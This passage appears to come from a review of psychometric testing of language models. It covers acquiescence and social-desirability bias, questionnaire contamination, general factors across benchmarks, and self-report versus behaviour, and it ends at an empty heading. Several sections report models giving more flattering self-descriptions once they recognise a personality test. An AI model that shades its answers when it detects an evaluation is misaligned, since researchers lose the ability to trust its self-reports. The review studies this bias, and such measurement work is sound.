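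Questionnaires written for models can also find stable differences. Contreras's instrument in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) produced five factors, none clearly matching a Big Five trait, that reappeared when the analysis used only the 25 models' average answers. But self-description items and scenario items ranked the models in unrelated orders, even when both targeted the same attribute (average r = −.07).

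### From the panel to a single model

The 84% figure comes from a panel of 56 models. Of these, 46 are open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a median size of 7.5 billion. The other ten are commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, which the team tested in April and May 2026. Ten models are too few for separate statistical conclusions. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but less strongly than those of the open models.

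Individual commercial models were also less biased than open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. On an index that averages bias across 14 measures, commercial models scored 0.23, open models 0.48, and the average human respondent 0.09. The human figure somewhat understates individual bias, because averaging thousands of people cancels out high and low leanings. Among the open models, bias declined only weakly with size, and not significantly for any trait.

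Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 on this index, so the panel's result can't be assumed to hold for each one. A model with a bias of 0.1 and a trait estimate of 1.8 on neuroticism would have described itself as calm on both kinds of item. Its score would reflect the items' content, though the model might still be playing a role. Researchers therefore need to report both the bias and the trait estimate for each model they profile.

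More recent evidence on survey simulation is also mixed. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the median text-generating model shifted by only 0.21 human standard deviations on an index of agreement. But every model distinguished forward- from reverse-keyed statements less sharply than people did. All the models also used a narrower part of the scale, which could shrink the gap between their responses to the two kinds of statement without any directional bias.

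The study counts each model as one respondent, but models from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, probably share much of their training, so the 56 models provide less independent evidence than 56 unrelated people would. Temperature zero is a smaller concern. It could turn a slight preference for one number into a constant answer, but the main pattern also appeared when the team measured the probabilities directly.

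Meyer and colleagues suggest a simple correction that nobody had tested. A researcher could reverse the rating scale for half of the items, so that 1 means "very accurate". Given only forward-keyed items, the model with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of +0.8 would answer 4.0 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale, its trait would lead to 2.8, the bias would raise this to 3.6, and flipping it back would give 2.4. The two halves average 3.2, the correct value, without any new items. This works only if the bias is towards high numbers. A model that tends to choose the words "very accurate" would choose them on both versions of the scale, and the researcher would still need reverse-keyed items to detect this bias.

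## Whether models answer to look good or because they know the test

Reverse-keyed items reveal a habit of choosing high numbers, but not socially desirable responding, which means choosing whichever answer makes the respondent look good. On a neuroticism scale, socially desirable responding produces the same answers as real calm.

Suppose a respondent moves every answer by an amount *s* towards the calm end. The two averages in Meyer and colleagues' method then become

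*F* = *θ* − *s* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *s* + *b*

and the trait estimate is *θ* − *s*. A model with a trait level of 3.0 that shifts its answers by 0.9 gets an estimate of 2.1, the same as a model whose level really is 2.1. The bias estimate stays at *b* in both cases. Meyer and colleagues' figures leave 16% of the differences between models in neuroticism to the trait, and some of that could be differences in *s*.

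Models may also know the test, because their training text probably includes published questionnaires, scoring keys and articles about typical results. The effect of this exposure on a model's answers is called instrument familiarity. Reverse-keyed items can't remove it either.

### Scores that depend on the number of questions

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, first clearly demonstrated socially desirable responding in language models. They used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the IPIP, varying the number of questions per prompt and starting a new chat for each batch. GPT-4's scores changed a lot between one question per prompt and 20.

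| Trait | One question at a time | 20 questions at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved an average of 1.20 standard deviations towards the end that people tend to prefer. A shift of that size would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. With 10 questions per prompt instead of 20, the average shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

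The team thinks the models respond to signs that someone is testing their personality. After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, with only one question per prompt, shifted its scores about as much as asking five questions per prompt did.

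The shift remained when the team reworded the items, changed their order or varied the temperature from 0 to 1.2. The team also wrote one version in which every item counted towards its trait, which gave an average shift of 0.76 points, and another in which every item counted against it, which gave 0.37. A habit of agreeing doesn't explain this difference well. If it did, the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have fallen between the two, but it was about 0.8. The reverse-keyed version relied on negations, which the models may have read less reliably.

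*Large language models just want to be liked*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes the result as "a desire to appear likable". The experiments show that scores change when a prompt contains evidence of a personality test, a change that doesn't require a desire.

Answers to single questions are also not necessarily the honest ones. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, gave four OpenAI models from 2024 questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle, either one question at a time or all at once. The models answered as "a random member of the public". In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the scores were significantly more desirable when the model saw all the questions together. For example, GPT-4o mini's score on an anxiety questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21 fell from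 15.8 to 7.7. However, its drinking score became less desirable, rising from 2.5 to 5.2.

The average anxiety score in a large study of the German public was about 3. All four models scored at least 13 when given the questions one at a time and between 7.6 and 10.1 when given the whole questionnaire, so the more flattering answers were also closer to the public's average. O'Malley suggests that a model given one question without context may partly be picking a middle option, although the drinking scores don't fit this. GPT-4's scores on Salecha and colleagues' single questions were also near 3, the midpoint of the scale, so part of its shift may have been a move away from noncommittal answers.

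O'Malley adds that a full questionnaire could change answers in other ways, for example by making the prompt sound more clinical. Salecha and colleagues' result helps address this, because a single question with a label moved the scores. But the label could also have changed the style of the answer without the model inferring that it was being tested.

### Honest and flattering answers from the same persona

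Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, adapted a method psychologists use to study faking in people. They wrote 50 personas with assigned Big Five levels and gave each to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models either to answer as honestly as possible or, in the "fake good" condition, to answer in a way that would "give a really good impression".

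They scored the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict the probability of each answer from the respondent's trait level and the properties of the item. For ratings on a seven-point scale, their model was

P(rating ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aθ* − *κ*ₖ))

*θ* is the trait level, with 0 as the average. *a* is how strongly the item depends on the trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed items. A higher threshold *κ*ₖ makes a rating of *k* or more less likely. If *a* is 1.5 and the threshold for a rating of 5 is 0.5, someone with an average trait level has a 38% chance of giving at least a 5, and someone one unit higher has a 73% chance. Software estimates *θ* from all the answers.

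For each persona, the team subtracted the honest estimate from the fake-good estimate. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation:

*d* = mean(*θ*_fake − *θ*_honest) / SD(*θ*_fake − *θ*_honest)

The sign for neuroticism is flipped, so a positive *d* always means a shift in the desirable direction. A large *d* can come from a small shift that is nearly the same for every persona. A mean shift of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a *d* of 2, but a mean shift of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a *d* of only 1.

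With ordinary ratings, the shift was positive and statistically significant for all nine models on all five traits. The shifts were similar in size to those in studies where people were told to fake their answers.

Okada and colleagues then built a questionnaire that is harder to fake. Each item presents two statements about different traits, and the respondent marks on a seven-point scale which one is more accurate and by how much. If both statements are equally flattering, a respondent told to make a good impression has no reason to prefer either. To match the statements, the team had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each from 1 to 9. They checked this method on 100 adjectives, where each model's ratings correlated .95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs whose desirability ratings differed by only 0.03 points on average.

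| Statement | Desirability | Paired statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about things | 2.70 | Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas | 2.63 |
| Get stressed out easily | 1.93 | Find it difficult to get down to work | 1.95 |
| Remain calm under pressure | 9.00 | Respect others | 9.00 |
| Am the life of the party | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy | 6.45 |

On this version, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, though some models still shifted noticeably. However, the pairs were often less accurate than ratings at recovering the trait levels the team had assigned to the personas. With the pairs, the correlation between assigned and estimated levels still reached at least .50 for most models, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. The lower accuracy may be partly due to having less data, because 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

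Instructing a model to impress shows how far its scores can move, but not how much it embellishes without being asked. The team's effect size could help measure that if researchers replaced the instruction with an ordinary testing situation.

### What an undistorted answer would be

Okada and colleagues assigned every persona a profile, so they could compare its answers with that profile. A model in its default state has no assigned profile to check against. If it describes itself as calm, researchers need to measure desirability independently of the trait to tell low neuroticism from a tendency to give flattering answers.

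Psychologists have studied whether people answer tests to look good since the 1950s. As *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) recounts, Edwards studied how a statement's judged desirability relates to the probability that people endorse it. Others built scales of clearly desirable or undesirable statements, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Someone who claims every such virtue is probably exaggerating, because few people have them all. But many chatbots apologise as soon as a user points out an error, so a chatbot's agreement with that statement could be accurate.

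Differences in desirability within one trait are more useful. "Cheer people up" and "Am the life of the party" both count towards extraversion, but Okada and colleagues' raters scored their desirability at 8.68 and 6.47. An extraverted respondent should agree with both, whereas a respondent that mainly picks flattering answers should agree more with the first. Some introversion statements, such as "Don't talk a lot" (4.98), are close to neutral, while "Dislike myself", a neuroticism statement, scored 1.02.

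Social desirability may explain why recent personality profiles of models differ from people's more on some traits than on others. According to *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Its extraversion score was 3.10, close to the human 3.18. GPT-4 also shifted least on extraversion in Salecha and colleagues' experiment. If desirability drives the profile, it should have the least effect on traits where the undesirable answers are least embarrassing. But a model could also really be conscientious, calm and only moderately outgoing.

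A person embellishes when her questionnaire answers describe her more favorably than she believes is accurate. It is unclear what would correspond to that belief in a model that developers trained to be agreeable. Rewarding patient and friendly answers during post-training could have made the model's ordinary replies more patient and also taught it to describe itself as patient. A researcher who subtracted everything desirable from its agreeableness score might then remove much of the trait along with the distortion.

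### Reciting the items and recognising what they measure

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested what 21 models knew about four published questionnaires: the 44-item BFI and three others on values, moral concerns and dark traits.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity to the real text) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a short definition of the trait |
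| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Name the trait that an item measures (F1, an accuracy index from 0 to 1) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing on the BFI |
| Give the points for each answer option (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that earns a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

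Han and colleagues conclude that the BFI and the values questionnaire are strongly contaminated, meaning that they appeared in the models' training data. The evidence is convincing for GPT-5, which filled in 84% of the missing keywords on the BFI and reconstructed items that were much closer to the originals than a definition of the trait would be. But the average model's reconstructed items were no closer to the originals than such a definition.

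The last three tasks are weaker evidence of memory. The prompts supplied the item, the trait and the answer options, and told the model to reverse the scoring where necessary. A psychology student who had never seen the BFI could match "has a forgiving nature" to agreeableness and reverse the scoring. Han and colleagues could have separated memory from understanding by setting the same tasks with new items. Their results show that GPT-5 can produce almost any score on request, but not that familiarity changes its answers when it fills in the questionnaire normally.

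In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote all 84 items of the BFI and the values questionnaire to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eight open models answered both versions, and the team measured how much of the variation in each model's item scores depended on which trait or value the item measured. On the BFI, this share fell in all eight models, from an average of 49% to 24%. Grouping the items at random would give about 9%. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, which could be chance.

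So some of the consistency in models' personality scores depends on recognisable wording. The rewritten items may also measure the trait less well for any respondent, and giving them to people could show whether they do. The rewriting removed the familiar text and the telltale trait words together, so it can't show which mattered. Salecha and colleagues found that models still shifted towards desirable answers when the items were paraphrased, which suggests that models don't need the memorised text to recognise what an item is about.

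Post-training seems to strengthen the effect of recognisable items. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports that Salecha and colleagues suspected post-training of causing the socially desirable answers. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after post-training. On the original values questionnaire, post-training raised the share of variation that depended on the value from 42% to 61%. On the rewritten one, the share stayed at 45%. Scores for prosocial constructs rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the published questionnaires. The team found no consistent pattern for the BFI, and four pairs of models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

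### A recall test in Lithuanian

Researchers can also look for memorisation where it is less likely. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer Lithuanian workplace questionnaires as 100 real employees, given only each person's age, job and workplace. Their fidelity score measures how closely the models' answers matched the statistical patterns in the employees' answers.

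To check whether memory explained these scores, they asked each model to recite an item given its number, or to give the next item after seeing the previous one. They counted an answer as recall if it was nearly identical to the published Lithuanian text. The highest recall rate was 4.7%, and 22 models recalled nothing. Some models responded that they didn't know, and others produced made-up but plausible items. The correlation between recall and fidelity was −.04.

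The low recall is good evidence that the models were not copying the Lithuanian items, but it doesn't rule out most forms of familiarity. Recall was zero for 22 models and below 5% for the rest, so it varied too little to correlate much with anything. The probe also tested only whether models could recite the items, and a model that can't recite them may still recognise them. The models may also have read the English versions or research that used them, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge. GLM 5.1 wrote English notes about the structure of the work-performance questionnaire, including its number of items, without reproducing the Lithuanian text.

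The study also can't show whether familiarity makes answers more flattering. Its fidelity score measures how closely the models' answers match the employees' answers, which may themselves be embellished, and the prompts told the models not to adjust for social desirability. Switching the questionnaires to English moved the average item rating by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two runs of the same test. Familiarity with the English text could have caused this, but so could differences between the translations.

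Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving a model both a questionnaire published after its training data ended and an older one on which people get nearly the same scores. If the model's scores differ much more than people's do, familiarity with the older one is a likely cause.

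## What a general factor across capability benchmarks measures

A model can't raise its score on a maths benchmark by choosing answers that make it look good, because only one answer is correct. But researchers still have to explain what the score measures beyond performance on that benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all the others. Some researchers think this pattern reflects a general ability, like the general factor in human ability tests. Others think it mostly reflects differences in model size.

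### From a table of scores to a factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, correlate every pair of columns across the models, and run a factor analysis on the correlations. With a single latent factor *g*, a model's score on benchmark *a*, in standard deviations from the average, is

*z*ₐ = *λ*ₐ *g* + *e*ₐ

where *λ*ₐ is the benchmark's loading and *e*ₐ is the part of the score that has nothing to do with *g*. If these leftover parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

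*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports the correlations among 12 tests across 591 models.

| Test | Correlation with word problems | Correlation with maths knowledge | Correlation with European history | Loading | Average score | Expected score at *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | – | .80 | .68 | .82 | 18% | 36% |
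| Mathematical knowledge | .80 | – | .80 | .97 | 43% | 63% |
| European history | .68 | .80 | – | .82 | 61% | 85% |

The squared loading for word problems is the product of that test's two correlations divided by the third correlation, which is .80 × .68 / .80 = .68, so the loading is .82. The other two loadings are calculated the same way. The squares of the three loadings average .77, so the factor accounts for 77% of the variation in these tests. The last column gives the expected scores for a model one standard deviation above average on the factor.

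This success isn't evidence for a general ability, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. With a fourth test, the single factor can fail. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, correlates .58 with word problems, .61 with mathematical knowledge and .79 with European history. These correlations imply three different loadings for HellaSwag (.70, .63 and .96), so one factor can't reproduce all six correlations.

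### One factor or three

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on memory tests and spatial puzzles. The average correlation between human ability tests is about .45 to .50, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. As Freiesleben notes, most psychologists accept this factor as a summary of the correlations but dispute whether it is a real attribute. The correlations could arise because all the tests depend on one mental capacity, or because each complex task needs several abilities and different tasks need overlapping sets of them.

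*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first such analysis of language models. It used the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, including summarising articles, solving maths problems and predicting the next token. The average correlation between tasks was .56. Three factors, which the team named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. The fit was poor (.70 on an index for which .95 is the usual minimum), as the team expected with so few models. A Bayesian method better suited to small samples produced much the same factors.

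The label "reasoning" is open to question, because the factor had high loadings on a test of social bias and on recognising toxic comments as well as on maths problems. The factor also mostly separates two models from all the others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.58 and 3.11, the next model scored 1.04, and the remaining 26 scored between −0.60 and 0.61. The two davinci models account for about 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores. They are successive versions of one system, so anything else OpenAI did differently with them could be mistaken for reasoning.

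Ilić and Gignac had many more language models and found a larger general factor. The average correlation between their tests was .73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They had expected four factors from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but the four-factor model produced negative variances for two factors, which is impossible. A single factor also fit poorly. They reached an acceptable fit with a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests.

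The higher correlations don't necessarily mean that ability is more general in models than in people. The tests had a median of 300 items, which made the scores very consistent, and models don't get tired. Among the six tests with 52 items or fewer, the average correlation was .63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger common factor. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, which is roughly what the models have already learned.

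Later results mostly resemble theirs. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component also accounted for 75% of the variation across eight Danish tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results to unmet preconditions, including the requirement that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities.

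### Using the common component to predict scores

Researchers can use these common dimensions for prediction without deciding what they are. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) did this with public results for about 100 models. The method starts with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, principal component analysis doesn't treat any of the variation as error, so a quirk of one benchmark can end up in a component. In one set of seven benchmarks and 77 models, the largest component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for 96.7%.

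Ruan's team treated the components as a model's capabilities. Within a family, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, they assumed that each capability grows with the logarithm of the computation used in training:

capability = *t* × log(computation) + *v*

The values of *t* and *v* differ between families, so two developers can use the same amount of computation and get models with different capabilities. An S-shaped curve then converts the capabilities into an expected score on another benchmark. The team could use simpler benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. Such predictions can succeed whether or not the components are abilities.

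The best-known single score of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale, so people can compare models released years apart even after the older benchmarks have become too easy. An S-shaped curve fitted to each benchmark gives the expected score at each ECI value.

The size of an ECI point depends on how the scale was built, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be the same increase in capability as a rise from 150 to 160. The index ranks models by their tendency to get high benchmark scores, and calling that tendency general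 intelligence adds a theoretical claim.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. One component explains about half of the variation, and all its weights are positive. Epoch estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened the dominant pattern somewhat.

A second, borderline component had high weights on agent tasks and negative weights on vision and the hardest maths problems. The top five models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Epoch therefore called it "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

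### Kearns on model size

In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined whether the dominant factor is a stand-in for the number of parameters. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles on things like logic, sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

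The average correlation between tasks was .64. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors together explained. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on that factor, although the factor analysis did not use model size.

In the scaling-law approach, capabilities depend on size, but every quirk of a benchmark counts as capability. Factor analysis allows for quirks but ignores size. Kearns combined the two:

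capability = *w* × log(size) + a part that size doesn't explain

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

The transformation accounts for guessing and the 100% ceiling. On a task with two options, it makes the step from 90% to 98% correct almost three times as large as the step from 75% to 83%. Kearns then compared versions of the factor model with and without size on the transformed scores.

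| Measure | Without size | With size | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ², mismatch with the data | 1,547 | 2,127 | Lower |
| CFI, improvement over a model with no relations between tasks | .984 | .978 | Higher |
| RMSEA, approximation error | .062 | .068 | Lower |
| AIC, fit with a penalty for extra parameters | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |

Kearns emphasises the last row, where including size helps. The other three measures are still acceptable but worse when size is included, probably because the model must then also account for how size relates to each of the 19 tasks, and can do so only through its five capabilities.

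In the model with size, three factors replace the dominant one and account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. The transformed model without size divides the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have split up the dominant factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor was "illusory", but the split doesn't show that it was a proxy for size. The new factors can also correlate with each other, and a general factor could still account for those correlations, as it does in the human theory.

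Kearns' figures also show that size can't be the whole explanation. Size accounted for at most 52% of the variation in scores on any task. If it were the only thing two tasks shared, their correlation could not be much above .52 (√.52 × √.52), but the average was .64. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation fell only to .48, about the level found among human ability tests.

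He also tested his model on tasks it hadn't seen. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated capabilities from the other 18, learned how they related to the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for Ruan's method and 3.561 for size alone. Kearns' model did better than Ruan's method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = .637). Most of that difference came from a single task about working out when someone was free. Without that task, the averages would be about 0.89 and 0.99.

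The thesis gives good evidence that size contributes to the factor, and weaker evidence for the model it proposes. Kearns makes no causal claim and notes that his results come from one set of multiple-choice tasks.

### Why models are not a random sample

When psychologists give ability tests to a thousand people, they can treat the results as roughly a thousand separate cases. But many language models begin as copies of other models. A developer releases a base model, and other people fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own purposes), so each copy starts with all the strengths and weaknesses of the original.

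Suppose two companies each release a base model, and one used better training material for both maths and history. Other people then publish a thousand slightly altered versions of each. Maths and history scores will correlate almost perfectly across the 2,000 models, although the data contain only two independent cases. Adding more altered versions would make the estimate look more precise without adding evidence that the two skills are related.

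Ilić and Gignac tried to reduce this problem. Their original list of 3,862 models included two whose names differed only in capital letters. They used clustering to remove near-duplicates, then treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and nearly the same name. Results were similar in less strictly filtered samples. But names are a rough guide to ancestry, because two models fine-tuned from the same base can have completely different names. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

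The mix of models' release dates also affects correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of .73 between benchmarks, and .68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding, but it warns that a wide range of dates inflates such figures. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a sample of three-year-olds and adults.

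Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than a human population. A share of variance such as 66% or 75% therefore describes a particular collection of models, and a different collection could give a different figure.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A common factor could come from one ability, from model size, from developers who train for many skills at once, or from shared ancestry among models. All four can produce the same table of correlations, much as Fried's simulated network of symptoms fit a single-factor model almost perfectly. But the four explanations predict different results when researchers compare models of equal size or train one model further on a single skill.

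| Source of the factor | Among models of the same size | After extra training on one skill |
|---|---|---|
| One ability that all the benchmarks use | Benchmarks still correlate | If the training improves the ability, other scores rise too, most on benchmarks with high loadings |
| Size | Correlations nearly disappear | Only the trained skill and close relatives improve |
| Training for many skills at once | Correlations remain if some developers have better data of every kind | Only the trained skill and close relatives improve |
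| Shared ancestry | Correlations remain between families but weaken within each family | Later copies of the model inherit the improvement |

Epoch AI compares two of these possibilities. In a "deep" world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, which raises every score. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want many skills. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make Claude exceptional at advanced maths.

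The factor scores that Burnell and colleagues published allow a rough test with size held fixed. Their sample included four sizes of GPT-3 and later versions of the same sizes that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The differences between the two versions, in units close to a standard deviation, were:

| Parameters | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
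| 6.7 billion | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| 13 billion | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| 175 billion (text-davinci-003) | +0.52 | +0.34 | +3.60 |

Size can't explain these differences, since both models in each pair are the same size. A single ability doesn't explain them well either, because the three smaller models became much worse at predicting text while their comprehension improved slightly. However, these are only four pairs of old models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between versions.

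A better experiment would train several copies of one current model, each on a different skill, and give them all the same wide set of benchmarks. If the copy trained on maths also became better at unrelated tasks, that would support the idea of a shared ability. Epoch suggests a related test of whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark still follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

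A failure to improve on unrelated tasks would be harder to interpret. Coaching can raise a pupil's score on one kind of puzzle without making her better at other kinds, and psychologists don't usually take this as proof that she has no general ability. Someone who believes models have a general ability could likewise say that the maths training didn't improve it. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify in advance what kind of training should improve the ability and how much the other scores should then rise.

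## Whether questionnaire answers agree with behaviour

Benchmarks score what a model does, whereas a personality questionnaire records how it describes itself. A bank that chooses a model for investment advice because the model rates itself as cautious is assuming that its advice will be cautious too. Psychologists who compared people's self-descriptions with their behaviour have often found very little agreement.

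### Weak agreement in people

Risk preference, a person's appetite for risk, is a useful example because researchers measure it in several ways. They ask people how willing they are to take risks (propensity questions) and how often they do risky things, such as drinking alcohol (frequency questions). In behavioural tasks, people choose between lotteries or decide how far to pump up a simulated balloon.

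Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 of these measures with 1,507 participants, whose answers Meyer and colleagues later compared with those of language models. Frey and colleagues found only weak correlations between propensity questions and behavioural tasks. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives the average correlations, which were .03 to .13 between the three kinds of measure and .08 to .20 within each kind.

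Frey and colleagues did find a general factor of risk preference in the self-report questions about propensity, and it extended to those about frequency. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which uses the same data, this factor had a reliability of .85 over six months in a subset of 109 participants. Ralph Hertwig, a member of the team, said in a press release distributed by the German science news service idw that the tasks clearly don't assess risk preference across situations.

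The questionnaires are more stable, but that doesn't show they are accurate. Frequency questions are also self-reports, so someone with a settled but mistaken picture of herself could answer both them and the questionnaires consistently.

### Explanations for the gap

Task scores may contain too little stable variation to correlate strongly with questionnaire answers. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 respondents. It estimated reliability, here the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at about .61 for propensity questions and .25 for behavioural tasks. Even if a question and a task measured the same attribute, random error would limit their correlation to about .39, or √(.61 × .25).

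This explains part of the gap. The highest average correlation between kinds of measure is .13. Dividing it by .39, as a rough correction for noise, gives .33, which is still weak.

Another explanation is that questionnaires and behavioural tasks involve different response processes. A person who rates her willingness to take risks can think back over holidays, jobs and investments. In a lottery task she works with the amounts and probabilities given, and a small change in how the task presents them may change her choice. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, start from evidence that people's risk preferences change considerably with the method of measurement. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy described themselves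 as slightly more tolerant of risk. The behavioural tasks showed no such relation on average, and their results varied a lot, which the researchers attribute to how each task presents the choice.

Questionnaires also usually ask about typical behaviour, whereas many laboratory tasks measure a person's best performance. Someone who often loses her temper at home may control herself for ten minutes while an experimenter watches. This distinction applies better to tests of self-control than to lotteries, which have no single best answer for everyone.

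### Asking about one particular act

Self-reports predict behaviour better when the question concerns the act itself. In Icek Ajzen's 1991 Theory of Planned Behavior, a person's intention predicts the act, and that intention is shaped by her attitude to the act, the expectations she feels from others (the "subjective norm"), and her sense that she can carry it out ("perceived behavioral control"). A good questionnaire item specifies the target, action, context and time. Instead of asking whether someone is health-conscious, a researcher might ask whether she intends to swim at the local pool every Tuesday next month.

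*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of many human studies in which intentions correlated with behaviour at about .47. It contrasts this with broad personality traits, whose correlations with specific behaviour rarely exceed .20. Intentions therefore account for about 22% of the variation in behaviour, and broad traits rarely account for more than 4%.

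Asking about a specific intention gives a better prediction, but the researcher has to know which act she wants to predict. An intention to swim on Tuesdays is little help in predicting what the same person will eat. A broad trait can be real and still correlate weakly with one act, since a trait is supposed to show across many acts taken together. So when a language model's neuroticism score fails to predict its behaviour on one task, that failure alone doesn't show that models differ from people.

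### Twelve models and their self-reports

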